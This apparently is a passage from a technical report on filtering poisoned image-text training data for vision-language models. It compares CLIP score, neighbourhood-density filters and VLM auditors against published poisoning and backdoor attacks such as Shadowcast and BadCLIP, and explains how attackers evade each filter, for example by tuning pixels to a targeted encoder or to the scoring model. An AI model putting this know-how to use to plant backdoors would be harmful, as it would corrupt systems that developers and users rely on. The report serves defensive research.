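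The choice of second captioner therefore matters a lot. A developer might use LLaVA to write the training captions and BLIP-3 to check them. If Wu and colleagues tried the same pictures on each captioner, at least 54% of all the pictures fooled both models. That is about three quarters of the pictures that fooled LLaVA, so the check would miss at least that share of the poisons. With CogVLM as the second captioner, no more than 19% of the pictures could have fooled both, and CogVLM's captions for about three quarters of the poisons would not count as mislabelled under Wu and colleagues' test. Most of those captions would presumably conflict with LLaVA's.

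Some developers already generate several captions per picture, but they use them to choose one caption, not to look for conflicts. Wu and colleagues imitated one such system, in which three captioners describe each picture and a program picks one caption, somewhat favoring those with higher CLIP scores. At the most random setting, the program picked a wrong caption for 38% of the altered pictures, and the image generator trained on the results still failed on 60% of requests for the poisoned subjects. When the program always picked the highest-scoring caption, 99% were wrong, because the attacker had also adjusted the pixels to raise the false caption's score. The three captions might have been more useful for flagging suspicious pictures. If two describe a statue and one describes a cat, somebody should look at the picture. This check would also raise false alarms, since captioners disagree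 about ordinary pictures too.

The meal photo needs a different second captioner. As with re-captioning, one with an unrelated encoder will probably agree with the text, so the filter will flag poisoned examples only about as often as clean ones. Only a captioner with the encoder that the attacker targeted is likely to expose the conflict between picture and text. LLaVA-1.5 might well do this for Xu and colleagues' default poisons. Although it wrote the first draft of their texts, it did so from the unaltered pictures.

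The closest measurements come from Versatile Data Cleanser, a filter that uses existing vision-language models to check whether a record's text is consistent with its image. Li and colleagues tested it as a baseline for TraceGuard. In one backdoor attack on an image-text matching model, the poisons were pictures stamped with a patch and paired with the wrong captions. The filter caught 98% of these but also removed 31% of the clean examples. It caught 14% of the Shadowcast poisons and none of the MP-Nav ones, and removed 23% of the clean examples each time. At those rates, filtering a dataset of 50 Shadowcast poisons and 3,500 clean examples would remove 7 poisons and about 820 clean examples. Deleting 23% of the dataset at random would remove about 12 poisons.

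## Scores that measure whether image and text match

A text filter misses the meal photo because it never uses the picture, and running a second captioner over every picture takes a lot of compute. Many developers already use a method that takes less compute and scores how well each record's picture and text match. They adopted it to clean up web data. Whether it also stops poisoned examples depends mostly on whether their text is false.

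### How CLIP score works

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pairs. The CLIP score of a record is the cosine similarity of its two vectors:

score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u is the image's vector, v is the text's vector, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

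Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the encoders turn a picture into (3, 4) and a caption into (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the score is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Another caption with the vector (−3, 4) also has length 5, but its products add up to −9 + 16 = 7, so its score is 7/25, or 0.28.

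Real pairs score much lower than 0.96. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. Pairs whose images contained no printed words had an average score of 0.32. Even that average was raised by filtering, because the makers of LAION-2B had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard every pair that scored below 0.28.

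The cut-off is meant to remove junk. Web captions come from whoever built the page, and many are file names, adverts or text left over from a picture that has since been removed. Such pairs tend to score low, and computing the score takes little compute, so a developer can screen billions of pairs.

A score that screens out junk may not screen out attackers, though. Anyone can download the scoring model and look up the cut-off, so an attacker can score poisons in advance and publish only those that pass. A poison only has to score higher than the worst honest pairs, and web data has plenty of bad ones. The score is also calculated for each pair separately, so it doesn't limit the combined effect of a group of poisons, which is what an attack depends on.

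### CLIP score against 19 attacks

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of CLIP score as a poison filter in their evaluation of TraceGuard. They rebuilt 19 attacks from the original papers or official code and kept each attack's poisoning rate. Eight target models that match or retrieve images and text, and nine target VLMs during fine-tuning. The other two originally targeted encoders trained on images alone, so Li and colleagues paired each image with a short text naming its class. The datasets ranged from 512 examples to about 592,000.

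Four filters, including TraceGuard, then marked examples for removal from each dataset before the target model trained on it. Li and colleagues gave the filters no information about whether there was an attack, how many examples were poisoned or what the attacker wanted. They used the true labels only afterwards, to calculate recall and false positive rates.

The table gives the recall of CLIP score and of a neighbourhood-density filter, which looks for images whose vectors lie unusually far from others. The average false positive rates were 4.6% for CLIP score and 3.8% for neighbourhood density.

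| Attack | Model in training | Recall, CLIP score | Recall, neighbourhood density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted Poisoning | Image-text matching | 100% | 0% |
| MM-Poison | Image-text matching | 100% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | Image-text matching | 98% | 13% |
| Patch Backdoor | Image-text matching | 97% | 5% |
| VL-Trojan | VLM | 97% | 9% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Image-text matching | 94% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Image-text matching | 26% | 6% |
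| PoisonedEncoder | Image-text matching (image-only attack) | 18% | 0% |
| BadSem | VLM | 13% | 4% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Image retrieval | 9% | 4% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | VLM | 8% | 4% |
| CBV | VLM | 8% | 13% |
| TrojVLM | VLM | 7% | 4% |
| BadMLLM | VLM | 6% | 1% |
| CorruptEncoder | Image-text matching (image-only attack) | 6% | 9% |
| TokenSwap | VLM | 6% | 5% |
| C² Attack | Image-text matching | 1% | 4% |
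| Shadowcast | VLM | 0% | 50% |
| MP-Nav | VLM | 0% | 10% |
| Average | | 36.5% | 7.4% |

CLIP score caught 36.5% of poisons on average, but that average is misleading because only BadCLIP++ had a rate close to it. The score caught more than nine in ten poisons from six attacks and at most about a quarter from the rest. It did best on attacks that pair an image with a caption about something else, such as Patch Backdoor and ToxicTextCLIP. On eight of the nine VLM attacks, it caught 6% of poisons on average, barely more than random deletion would have. With 50 Shadowcast poisons among 3,500 clean examples, it would remove about 180 clean examples and none of the poisons.

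Part of the low recall comes from the cut-off rather than the score. The false positive rates all lie between 3.5% and 5.2%, which suggests that the filter removed about the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset. Half of the examples in the TokenSwap test were poisoned, so removing 5% could have caught at most 10% of them. A developer who doesn't know how much of a dataset is poisoned can't know how much to remove.

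The BadCLIP result deserves less weight than the others. When Li and colleagues compared the scores of clean and poisoned examples directly in a separate experiment, a cut-off that flagged 5% of the clean examples flagged only 2% of the BadCLIP poisons. They do not explain why this differs from the 98% in the main comparison.

Recall is also only a rough guide to how the trained model behaves. The CLIP-score filter removed 94% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, but the attack's success rate fell only from about 93% to 47%. It removed 18% of the PoisonedEncoder poisons, yet that attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero. It removed none of the MP-Nav poisons, and that attack's success rate still fell by 13 points, so some of these changes probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Shadowcast still succeeded about 97% of the time after filtering.

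### When the text is true

The simplest reason a matching score misses a poisoned example is that the text accurately describes the image. The text with the meal photo, for instance, describes the bowl of vegetables and the sandwich it shows. If the scoring encoder gives the photo a vector that fits what a person sees, the example scores like any other accurate description. The score could differ if the scorer used the same encoder that the attacker targeted.

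In Li and colleagues' separate experiment, the typical Shadowcast poison's score differed from the typical clean score by about half the width of the middle 50% of clean scores. But the poisons' scores were bunched together, and only 2% of them lay beyond the cut-off that flagged 5% of clean examples. The clean data contained far worse matches than the poisons did. If clean scores follow a bell curve, a developer would have to discard roughly 23% of the clean examples to remove half of these poisons.

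The score also didn't reflect how dangerous the poisons were. Li and colleagues made weaker versions of five attacks without changing the number of poisons. The three versions of Shadowcast succeeded 10%, 55% and 97% of the time, and even the strongest was nearly impossible to separate from clean examples by CLIP score. For the other four attacks, the typical poison's score hardly differed from the typical clean example's score.

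Other poisoned examples, such as those in the Concept-Guided Backdoor, add the attacker's phrase to an otherwise accurate caption. CLIP turns the whole text into one vector, so a few planted words may change it only slightly. OpenAI's CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so anything an attacker adds after that point doesn't affect the score. Answers in visual instruction data are often long enough for an attacker to do this.

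Short answers cause the opposite problem. If the question is about the colour of a car, the answer "Red" may score badly even though it is correct, because it describes very little of the picture. A developer can score the question and answer together, but many questions don't describe the picture much either. A cut-off designed for web captions could therefore remove many honest question-answer pairs while passing a paragraph about a healthy meal.

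### When the text is false

CLIP score should do better on the statue photo, since the caption says "cat" but a person sees a statue. Wu and colleagues tested this on text-to-image training data. Their image-quality and caption-quality filters caught almost nothing. They also tried two other filters, again set to remove 5% of the clean pairs.

A filter based on the image generator's training loss caught 45% of the poisoned pairs. It removes the pairs with the highest loss, because mislabelled pictures tend to produce a higher loss. If an attacker had planted 125 pictures per subject, about 69 would remain, more than enough for the attack to work. Wu and colleagues also point out that the clean pairs with a high loss are probably the unfamiliar ones, which are the most useful for training.

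This filter might catch fewer statue photos in a VLM's training data. The loss could be lower there because the VLM's own encoder may respond to the perturbation.

Filtering by CLIP score caught every mislabelled picture. The perturbation had fooled the captioner, but the CLIP model that computed the score evidently still gave the picture a vector that didn't fit a caption about a cat. But the filter caught only 6% of images optimised to account for the alignment score and 13% of images built to fool unseen captioners. At 6%, about 117 of 125 pictures would get through.

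The filter is still worth running, since it takes little compute and catches attackers who haven't prepared for it. It also works well on many ordinary dirty-label poisons, as Li and colleagues' results for Patch Backdoor and Targeted Poisoning confirm. But the 100% figure comes from one attack that wasn't designed to evade the filter, and an attacker can learn that a developer uses CLIP score by reading the developer's documentation.

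### When the picture contains words

A pair can also get a high score because the picture contains the words of the caption. Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B and found printed words in about 55% of the images. In about 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words. They call such captions "parrot captions". Many of the highest-scoring pairs were book covers, posters, advertisements and slides.

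Lin and colleagues measured how much the words in the images contributed to the scores. They used software to paint over the words, filling each area from its surroundings, and then scored the images again with the same captions. As a control, they painted over areas that matched the shape and position of text in other images.

| Images | Average CLIP score |
| --- | --- |
| No printed words | 0.322 |
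| Printed words, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Words that match the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Control areas painted over | 0.334 |

Painting over the matching words reduced the average score by 0.037, while painting over the control areas hardly changed it. That drop is large, about two-thirds of the gap between the average of 0.336 and the cut-off of 0.28.

Lin and colleagues also tested images that showed only a word on a plain background, comparing each image with the word it contained. The average score was 0.317 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 with OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B. A blank card with the word "cat" on it would probably pass the 0.28 cut-off, and with OpenAI's model it would score about as well as an ordinary pair from LAION-2B.

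CLIP-score filtering may help create this bias towards captions that repeat words shown in the image. LAION-2B's makers selected pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, which favours such captions, and OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION-2B, favours them even more. Lin and colleagues found that about 6% of caption words also appeared in the images in CC12M, which was filtered with rules instead of CLIP, compared with 15% in LAION-2B. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the filter may not account for the whole gap.

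Pairs with higher scores can make worse training data. Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on sets of 3 million pairs, grouped by how far the score fell when they painted over the printed words in the images. The group whose scores fell most had the highest average score, 0.376, but the model trained on it identified only 0.9% of the pictures in ImageNet. A model trained on pairs whose scores rose when the words were covered identified 18.1%, although their average score was 0.319.

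Lin and colleagues studied data quality and did not test any poisons, but their results suggest that a dirty-label poison could pass a CLIP-score filter if the false caption also appeared in the picture, for example on a sign. A fairly direct check is to find the words with text recognition, paint over them and score the picture again. A developer can then look more closely at pairs whose scores drop sharply.

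Lin and colleagues tried the simpler approach of discarding every image with detected text. From the rest, they kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a good appearance rating, then trained a new CLIP model on the remaining 107 million. Its average score on the words printed on plain backgrounds was only 0.163. Filtering a VLM's training data this way, though, would remove much of what it needs to learn to read. In another experiment, an image-text model they trained only on pictures without words scored 13.7% on questions about text in images, against 19.1% for one trained only on pictures with words.

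Two other released CLIP models, trained on unfiltered web data, averaged 0.268 and 0.338 on words printed on plain backgrounds. Lin and colleagues ran this test only on versions of CLIP from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show whether newer encoders have the same weakness. A developer can check any scorer for it by repeating the test.

### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

Neighbourhood-density filters test whether a picture's vector lies in an unusually empty region, not whether the picture matches its text. The method looks very strong in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which studied attacks on the training of CLIP itself.

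Huang and colleagues first trained a CLIP model on the untrusted data and used it to compute a vector for each image. They then took random batches of images and measured the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. One of their measures, the simplified local outlier factor, compares that distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ dₖ(q) / dₖ(o)

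where q is the image, o runs over its k nearest neighbours, and dₖ is the distance from an image to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.9 for q and 0.3 for each neighbour, the score is 3. An image about as isolated as its neighbours scores about 1.

Backdoored pictures stood out because training had turned the trigger into a strong feature, so pictures stamped with the same patch ended up close together and far from everything else. They were also rare. With one poison in every 10,000 examples, a batch of 1,024 that contains a poison has about a 90% chance of containing no others, in which case all the poison's neighbours are clean pictures far from it.

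Huang and colleagues reported results as AUC, the probability that a random poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Their three best measures reached 97% to almost 100% on ten attacks when the CLIP model used a ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder. With a newer vision transformer, they ranged from 69% to 99.7%, with the lowest results on a clean-label attack. They also tested the detector from SafeCLIP, which compares image and text vectors much as CLIP score does, and its AUC was only 44% to 92%.

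The filter also worked as a defence. Huang and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of the image-caption pairs in CC3M and trained new models on the rest. The attack success rate fell below 1% for all but two of the attacks, with no significant loss of accuracy on clean images.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the same method caught 7.4% of poisons on average and removed nothing from three of the datasets. It did best on Shadowcast, where it caught 50% of poisons, but the attack still succeeded as often as before.

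The two teams' different measures of success can't fully explain the difference in their results. Against Patch Backdoor, the filter caught 4.8% of the poisons while removing about 5% of the clean examples. Even if it had ranked every other poison immediately after the removed examples, its AUC could not have exceeded about 95%. Huang and colleagues reported an AUC of more than 99.7% for a patch trigger with the ResNet-50.

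Li and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the settings differ in ways that could matter. Huang and colleagues' detector depends on a model that has already trained on the poisons, while the 2026 comparison is about filtering before the target model trains. There is no particular reason to expect an encoder that has never trained on the trigger to place a stamped picture far from similar pictures without the stamp. The same applies to a VLM with a frozen encoder, since fine-tuning never changes the encoder's image vectors. Huang and colleagues say that detection takes 15 minutes on four graphics cards for a dataset of millions of examples, but training the CLIP model takes about 100 hours on one such card.

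The attacks also differ. Huang and colleagues mostly tested visible or repeated triggers, at rates of 0.01% to 0.1% of the data. Many of the attacks in the later comparison have no such trigger, and some use far more poisons. When half of a dataset is poisoned, as in the TokenSwap test, a poison may have many others nearby. MP-Nav poisons are also clustered, because the attack chooses its images from one visual neighbourhood. A simple measure of image density caught 75% of them at a 5% false positive rate, but at most 7% of the poisons in each of the other four attacks Li and colleagues examined this way.

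A picture can have an unusual position without anyone having planted it. When Huang and colleagues ran their detector on the original CC3M, it flagged placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available", which still had their old captions. It also flagged a birthday-cake picture that appeared 798 times in near-identical form with the same caption. They recovered a trigger pattern from their trained model and found that adding it to other pictures made the model classify them as the birthday cake 92% of the time. The repeated picture worked as a backdoor, though nobody seems to have intended it.

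Averaging several of these measures doesn't seem to help. As a control, Li and colleagues ranked examples by their average position on CLIP score and three density measures, then removed as many as TraceGuard had. The BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 89% both with no filter and after deleting the same number of examples at random. The BadCLIP attack succeeded 62% of the time after the combined filter and 58% after random deletion.

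## Auditing models that see through the same vision encoder

CLIP score can miss a single false claim in a long answer, but a VLM can check each claim directly. The developer gives it the picture, the question and the answer from a record, and asks whether the answer is right. A VLM that does this job is an auditor. Developers usually want a score and not just a yes or no, so that they can choose a cut-off, and they can calculate one from the probabilities that the auditor assigns to the two replies:

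score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the auditor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

An auditing model can also assess short answers, such as "Red", that CLIP score handles badly. But it receives the picture only as vectors from a vision encoder. If the attacker prepared the picture for that encoder, the model checks the text against what the attacker made the picture look like to the encoder.

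### What VDC caught and what it removed by mistake

Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) is the auditor in Li and colleagues' comparison of filters. It uses a VLM to derive answers from the image, then judges the record's text against them. It caught 46.9% of the poisons on average, more than any other filter except TraceGuard, but it also removed 23.0% of the clean examples. The table gives its results on all nine VLM attacks and on five attacks against models that match or retrieve images and text.

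| Attack | Model in training | Training data | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-Poison | Image-text matching | COCO | 99% | 10% |
| Patch Backdoor | Image-text matching | CC3M | 98% | 31% |
| BadCLIP++ | Image-text matching | CC3M | 90% | 31% |
| VL-Trojan | VLM | MIMIC-IT | 86% | 16% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Image retrieval | CIRR | 75% | 66% |
| Targeted Poisoning | Image-text matching | CC3M | 32% | 31% |
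| BadSem | VLM | COCO | 32% | 11% |
| TokenSwap | VLM | Flickr30K | 19% | 16% |
| TrojVLM | VLM | LLaVA-Instruct | 18% | 20% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | VLM | COCO | 15% | 10% |
| Shadowcast | VLM | CC-SBU Align | 14% | 23% |
| BadMLLM | VLM | COCO and MIMIC-CXR | 12% | 8% |
| CBV | VLM | COCO and VQAv2 | 8% | 11% |
| MP-Nav | VLM | CC-SBU Align | 0% | 23% |

VL-Trojan is the only VLM attack on which VDC did well. CLIP score also caught 97% of those poisons, so their text evidently didn't match their images. On the other eight VLM attacks, VDC removed an average of 15% of the poisons and 15% of the clean examples, no better than deleting records at random. It did worse than random on Shadowcast, perhaps because the attacker's descriptions are more accurate than the clean ones.

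The false positive rate depended almost entirely on the dataset. It was 31% in all five of the comparison's attacks on CC3M, whose captions come from web pages, and about 10% in the four on COCO alone or COCO with VQAv2. People wrote COCO's captions to describe the pictures. Some of the clean examples that VDC removed from CC3M were probably bad pairs that a developer would want removed anyway. The rate on CIRR was 66% for a different reason. Its texts are search queries that describe how the wanted picture should differ from another one, so an auditor that checks whether the text describes the picture will reject them. Visual instruction data also mix many kinds of question and answer, so a single auditing prompt is unlikely to suit all of them.

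Li and colleagues trained models on the data left after VDC's filtering. VL-Trojan's success rate fell by 96 percentage points, Shadowcast's by 0.2 and MP-Nav's by 0.8. BadCLIP++'s success rate fell by only 24 points, although VDC had removed nine in ten of its poisoned examples.

### Which models share an encoder

LLaVA-1.5 is a useful example because people caption pictures with LLaVA models, fine-tune them on new data, and could easily use them as auditors. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP that divides each picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA-1.5 and another open model, OpenFlamingo-9B, as using this encoder. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) lists BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 among the VLMs with CLIP image encoders, and describes a single pattern of pixel changes that disrupts many CLIP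 encoders and the VLMs built on them.

| Model | Possible role | Vision encoder | Overlap with LLaVA-1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Captioner, auditor or model in training | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Complete |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | Captioner, auditor or model in training | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Complete |
| BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 | Captioner, auditor or model in training | An encoder of the CLIP type | Related |
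| BLIP-3 | Captioner or auditor | A different vision transformer from LLaVA's | Separate, but the same pictures often fool both |
| CogVLM | Captioner or auditor | A newer, differently trained vision transformer | The least of the open models here |
| LLaVA-1.5 with a FARE, TeCoA or SimCLIP encoder | Auditor or model in training | ViT-L/14 with extra training against altered pictures | Same architecture, different behaviour |
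| TraceGuard | Filter | CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller version | Related |
| Large commercial VLMs | Captioner or auditor | Unpublished | Unknown |

A team that fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 on captions from LLaVA-1.5 and audits them with OpenFlamingo would have three models from two projects and one encoder.

The differences in their language models may not help much. Mei and colleagues altered pictures using only the encoder, without access to the connector, the language model or the question. The altered pictures still reduced VLMs' scores by up to 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on answering questions. For a linear connector, they also prove that

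‖change in the language model's input‖ ≥ σ · ‖change in the encoder's vectors‖

where σ is the smallest singular value of the connector's weight matrix and is greater than zero. In other words, the connector can shrink a change in the picture's vectors but can't remove it. This doesn't mean that two language models will make the same mistake. The attack aimed for any wrong output, whereas a poisoner needs a particular false caption. But an auditor that differs from the captioner only in its language model starts from the same corrupted vectors.

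### When a second check adds something

Two checks err independently on a set of poisons if the chance that one misses a poison is the same whether or not the other missed it. For auditors A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If models A and B miss poisoned examples independently, the chance that both miss one is the product of their miss rates. If they share a vision encoder, B tends to miss what A missed, so the chance that both miss one is close to A's miss rate alone, and B adds little.

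The following numbers are invented to show how much difference a shared encoder makes. Suppose a dataset has 50 poisoned examples and 3,500 clean ones. Auditors A and B each miss 30% of the poisoned examples and wrongly reject 5% of the clean ones, and the developer deletes any record that either auditor rejects. If A and B share an encoder, assume that B also misses 90% of the poisoned examples that A misses and repeats 90% of A's false alarms.

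| Auditors | Poisons left | Clean examples removed | Poisons an attacker must plant to keep 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 15 | 175 | 100 |
| Two that share an encoder | 13.5 | 193 | 111 |
| Two that are independent | 4.5 | 341 | 333 |
| Three that are independent | 1.4 | 499 | 1,111 |

The last column uses 30 because that was enough for the wrong-label attacks in *Shadowcast* to work most of the time. The attacker has to plant 11 more poisons if the auditor has the same encoder, and 233 more if the auditor is independent. The developer also loses more clean data with an independent auditor, because auditors that make different mistakes on poisons will usually make different mistakes on clean records too.

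Two detectors can miss the same poisons for reasons other than a shared encoder. CLIP score and VDC work quite differently, but both test whether the text fits the image, so both miss poisons whose text does fit. On the eight VLM attacks other than VL-Trojan, they would together have caught only 21% of the poisons even if they had never caught the same one.

A developer also cannot show that auditors are independent by testing them on ordinary data. Two models may often disagree about blurry photographs and still make the same mistake on a picture that someone has altered to mislead both.

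### The two photos under two auditors

How an auditor interprets the meal photo and the statue photo depends on the vectors it receives. The attacker used the statue photo to target the captioner's encoder and the meal photo to target the encoder of the model in training. The table's entries are inferred from how the two attacks work, not from tests.

| | Statue photo, with a caption about a cat | Meal photo, with a true description of a healthy meal |
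| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor with the targeted encoder | Accepts it, because the vectors resemble a cat | May reject it, because the vectors resemble a hamburger and fries |
| Auditor with a different encoder | Rejects it, because the vectors resemble a statue | Accepts it, because the vectors resemble a salad and a sandwich |

"May reject" is weaker than the other entries because the auditor's prompt includes a fluent paragraph about vegetables, and a language model can tend to agree with a detailed description when the vectors are ambiguous. They can be ambiguous because the perturbation moves them towards those of junk food but doesn't necessarily make them identical.

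The entries for the statue photo are well supported. Fewer than 1% of the pictures that Wu and colleagues prepared against one captioner misled another, so almost any other open captioner would have exposed them if used as an auditor. The support for the meal photo is indirect. VDC flagged Shadowcast poisons less often than clean examples, as expected of an auditor with a different encoder. But Shadowcast poisons generally still work on VLMs they weren't made for, so some of the burger-like signal must reach other encoders, and an auditor with a different encoder might flag a few of these pictures.

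Li and colleagues reran TraceGuard on all 19 attacks with a different encoder, which seems at first to test the table. These are the results for the two attacks that pair altered pictures with truthful text about something else.

| Encoder in the filter | Shadowcast: recall | Shadowcast: false positive rate | MP-Nav: recall | MP-Nav: false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 7.4% | 100% | 4.5% |
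| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.3% | 0% | 11.3% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% | 5.1% | 0% | 5.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 53.3% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% | 7.4% | 0% | 9.7% |

The encoders most like the targeted one did not consistently catch the most poisons, as they should have if the two-by-two table were all that mattered. The experiment followed the original attack, which by default targeted LLaVA-1.5 and therefore CLIP ViT-L/14. Three smaller encoders from OpenAI's CLIP family caught 100%, 3% and 2% of the Shadowcast poisons, while SigLIP, trained with a different objective, caught them all.

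The experiment is a poor test of the table, though. None of the five encoders is ViT-L/14, so the row for the targeted encoder remains untested. TraceGuard also doesn't check whether a text fits its picture. Its last step can select records by shared phrases, whichever encoder supplied the vectors. That may have happened with Shadowcast, since SigLIP and the default encoder gave the same false positive rate to two decimal places, which suggests that the filter removed the same records both times. The experiment does show that a filter's results with one encoder are weak evidence of its results with another, so a developer who swaps encoders to gain diversity has to measure the filter again.

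### Auditing with the encoder of the model in training

A developer who keeps the encoder frozen has a particular reason to audit with the same encoder. An auditor that uses it checks whether a record's text fits the encoder's vectors, and a record that fits should teach the model little that is false.

Suppose a team captions pictures with LLaVA-1.5 and then fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 on the result. An auditor with CLIP ViT-L/14 would accept the statue photo, which would do this model little harm, and might reject the meal photo, which could damage it. If the team instead trains a model with another encoder, the statue photo becomes dangerous, and an auditor with that encoder should reject it. When the encoder is frozen, the best auditor may therefore be the base model before any fine-tuning.

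This argument assumes the auditor is accurate, which no published study seems to have tested on poisoned data. Choosing an auditor to match one model's encoder also protects only that model. The makers of a public collection such as *FineVision* can't know which encoders other people will train with, so they would do better to use auditors with several different encoders.

### How often the same picture fools several captioners

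Attackers can prepare for auditors that use different encoders by altering a picture so that it misleads many encoders. In Wu and colleagues' text-to-image study, pictures altered this way fooled LLaVA 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%. If the errors of LLaVA and BLIP-3 were independent, about 59% of the pictures (0.73 × 0.81) would still fool both. Independent errors therefore help little when each auditor alone misses most of the poisons. CogVLM alone would let through 19%, and adding the other two would reduce this to about 11% if the errors of all three were independent.

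CogVLM's false captions were also less convincing. They matched the target picture 64% as well as the target's own caption did, against 73% for LLaVA and 75% for BLIP-3, and they kept more of what the original picture showed. If CogVLM resisted because of its newer encoder, as Wu and colleagues suggest, it could lose that advantage once attackers target similar encoders. Diversity here means using a different encoder from the attacker's, and a developer can only guess which one that is.

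How a developer combines several captioners matters as much as which ones they choose. When Wu and colleagues had a program choose almost at random among three captions for each picture, 38% of its choices were wrong. The pictures came from the version of the attack that anticipates defences, which the researchers tested mainly on CogVLM. If the pictures fooled only that captioner, a random choice would be wrong about a third of the time, which is close to the result. Two of the three captions were probably correct, so a majority vote might have rejected most of the false ones.

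When the program always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99% of the chosen captions were wrong. An image generator trained on them failed on 84% of requests for the poisoned subjects, compared with 10% for a generator trained on clean pictures captioned by the same system. The three captioners were partly independent, but choosing by CLIP score made the result depend on a single check that the attacker had prepared for.

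### Encoders hardened against altered pictures

Some researchers retrain an encoder on altered pictures so that small pixel changes affect its vectors less. FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP are ViT-L/14 encoders hardened this way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026) replaced the ordinary CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with each of these, without changing the connector or language model, and tested the model on questions about pictures.

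Pictures altered to mislead ordinary CLIP carried over only weakly to the hardened encoders, but those altered to mislead one hardened encoder carried over better to the others. Wang and colleagues' maps of which pixels affect each encoder may explain this. The maps for ordinary encoders are noisy and agree little with each other, while those for hardened encoders concentrate on the same meaningful parts of the picture. An auditor with a hardened encoder could therefore be a good second check on a captioner that uses ordinary CLIP. Two auditors with different hardened encoders would be less independent of each other, because the same altered picture is more likely to mislead both.

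How much less is unclear. Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers with a budget of 4/255 and found that pictures altered against one hardened model fooled other hardened models 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 14% to 42% for direct attacks on each model. In most pairings, the transfer rate was between a tenth and a third of the direct rate. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", seems too strong for these classifiers.

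The warning applies much better to image cleaning. A developer might try to make two auditors independent by cleaning the picture differently for each. Wang and colleagues altered pictures to get past one stand-in purifier and tested them on eight others, which ranged from simple filters and JPEG compression to diffusion methods such as DiffPure. The classifier behind these purifiers misclassified the altered pictures 80.4% of the time on average. In the earlier work on captioners, DiffPure had stopped nearly every altered picture, but those attackers hadn't prepared for purification.

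However, the statue photo works only if the auditor accepts the word "cat", so the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues tested attacks on ordinary classifiers with a budget of 16/255, the strongest method fooled other models 71.9% of the time if any wrong label counted, but 11.7% of the time if the model had to give a particular label. If an altered picture merely confuses a hardened auditor, the auditor would probably still reject the false caption.

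Attackers can also use a hardened model to prepare their pictures. Mei and colleagues report that pictures altered against hardened encoders transfer more widely across VLMs than pictures altered against ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with classifiers. With changes of size 16/255, pictures prepared on a hardened model fooled ordinary models 78.5% of the time, against 6.2% for those prepared on an ordinary one. They caution that changes this large may damage the picture for any model.

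Hardening the auditor's encoder probably won't help it catch the meal photo. If the encoder ignores the perturbation, it represents the photo as a salad and a sandwich, which matches the text, so the auditor finds no mismatch. A hardened encoder would help more in the model being trained, because that model would also represent the photo as a salad and a sandwich and learn nothing false from the record.

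### What a second auditor buys

Deleting every record that either auditor rejects discards many clean examples with auditors like VDC. If two independent auditors each rejected 23% of 3,500 clean examples, this rule would remove about 1,425 of them, or 41%.

The developer could use the disagreements instead. An honest mistake, such as a distant dog captioned "sheep", should look wrong through any encoder that represents the dog properly, so both auditors will tend to reject it. Both will tend to pass an honest, accurate record. If one auditor uses the encoder that the attacker targeted, the statue photo and the meal photo should each pass one auditor and fail the other. A split verdict is therefore a reason to suspect that someone altered the pixels, and the developer can examine those records and others from the same source. How many honest records would also split the auditors is an open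 question.

An attacker who alters the statue photo to fool both encoders keeps the auditors from disagreeing, since both accept the word "cat". The same approach hurts an attacker who uses the meal photo. To poison a VLM whose encoder they don't know, they need pictures that look like junk food to many encoders. Every auditor with one of those encoders then sees a hamburger paired with a paragraph about avocados.

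## Image hashes and near-duplicate search

Every auditor depends on a vision encoder, and an attacker may have designed the image to fool that encoder. Image hashes, which are short strings of bits computed from images, partly avoid this weakness because the older kinds don't use a neural network. Comparing two hashes takes almost no time, so developers can use them on billions of images. But a hash is computed only from the image, so it can show whether two images are the same or nearly the same, but not whether an image matches the text in its record.

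### Exact, perceptual and learned hashes

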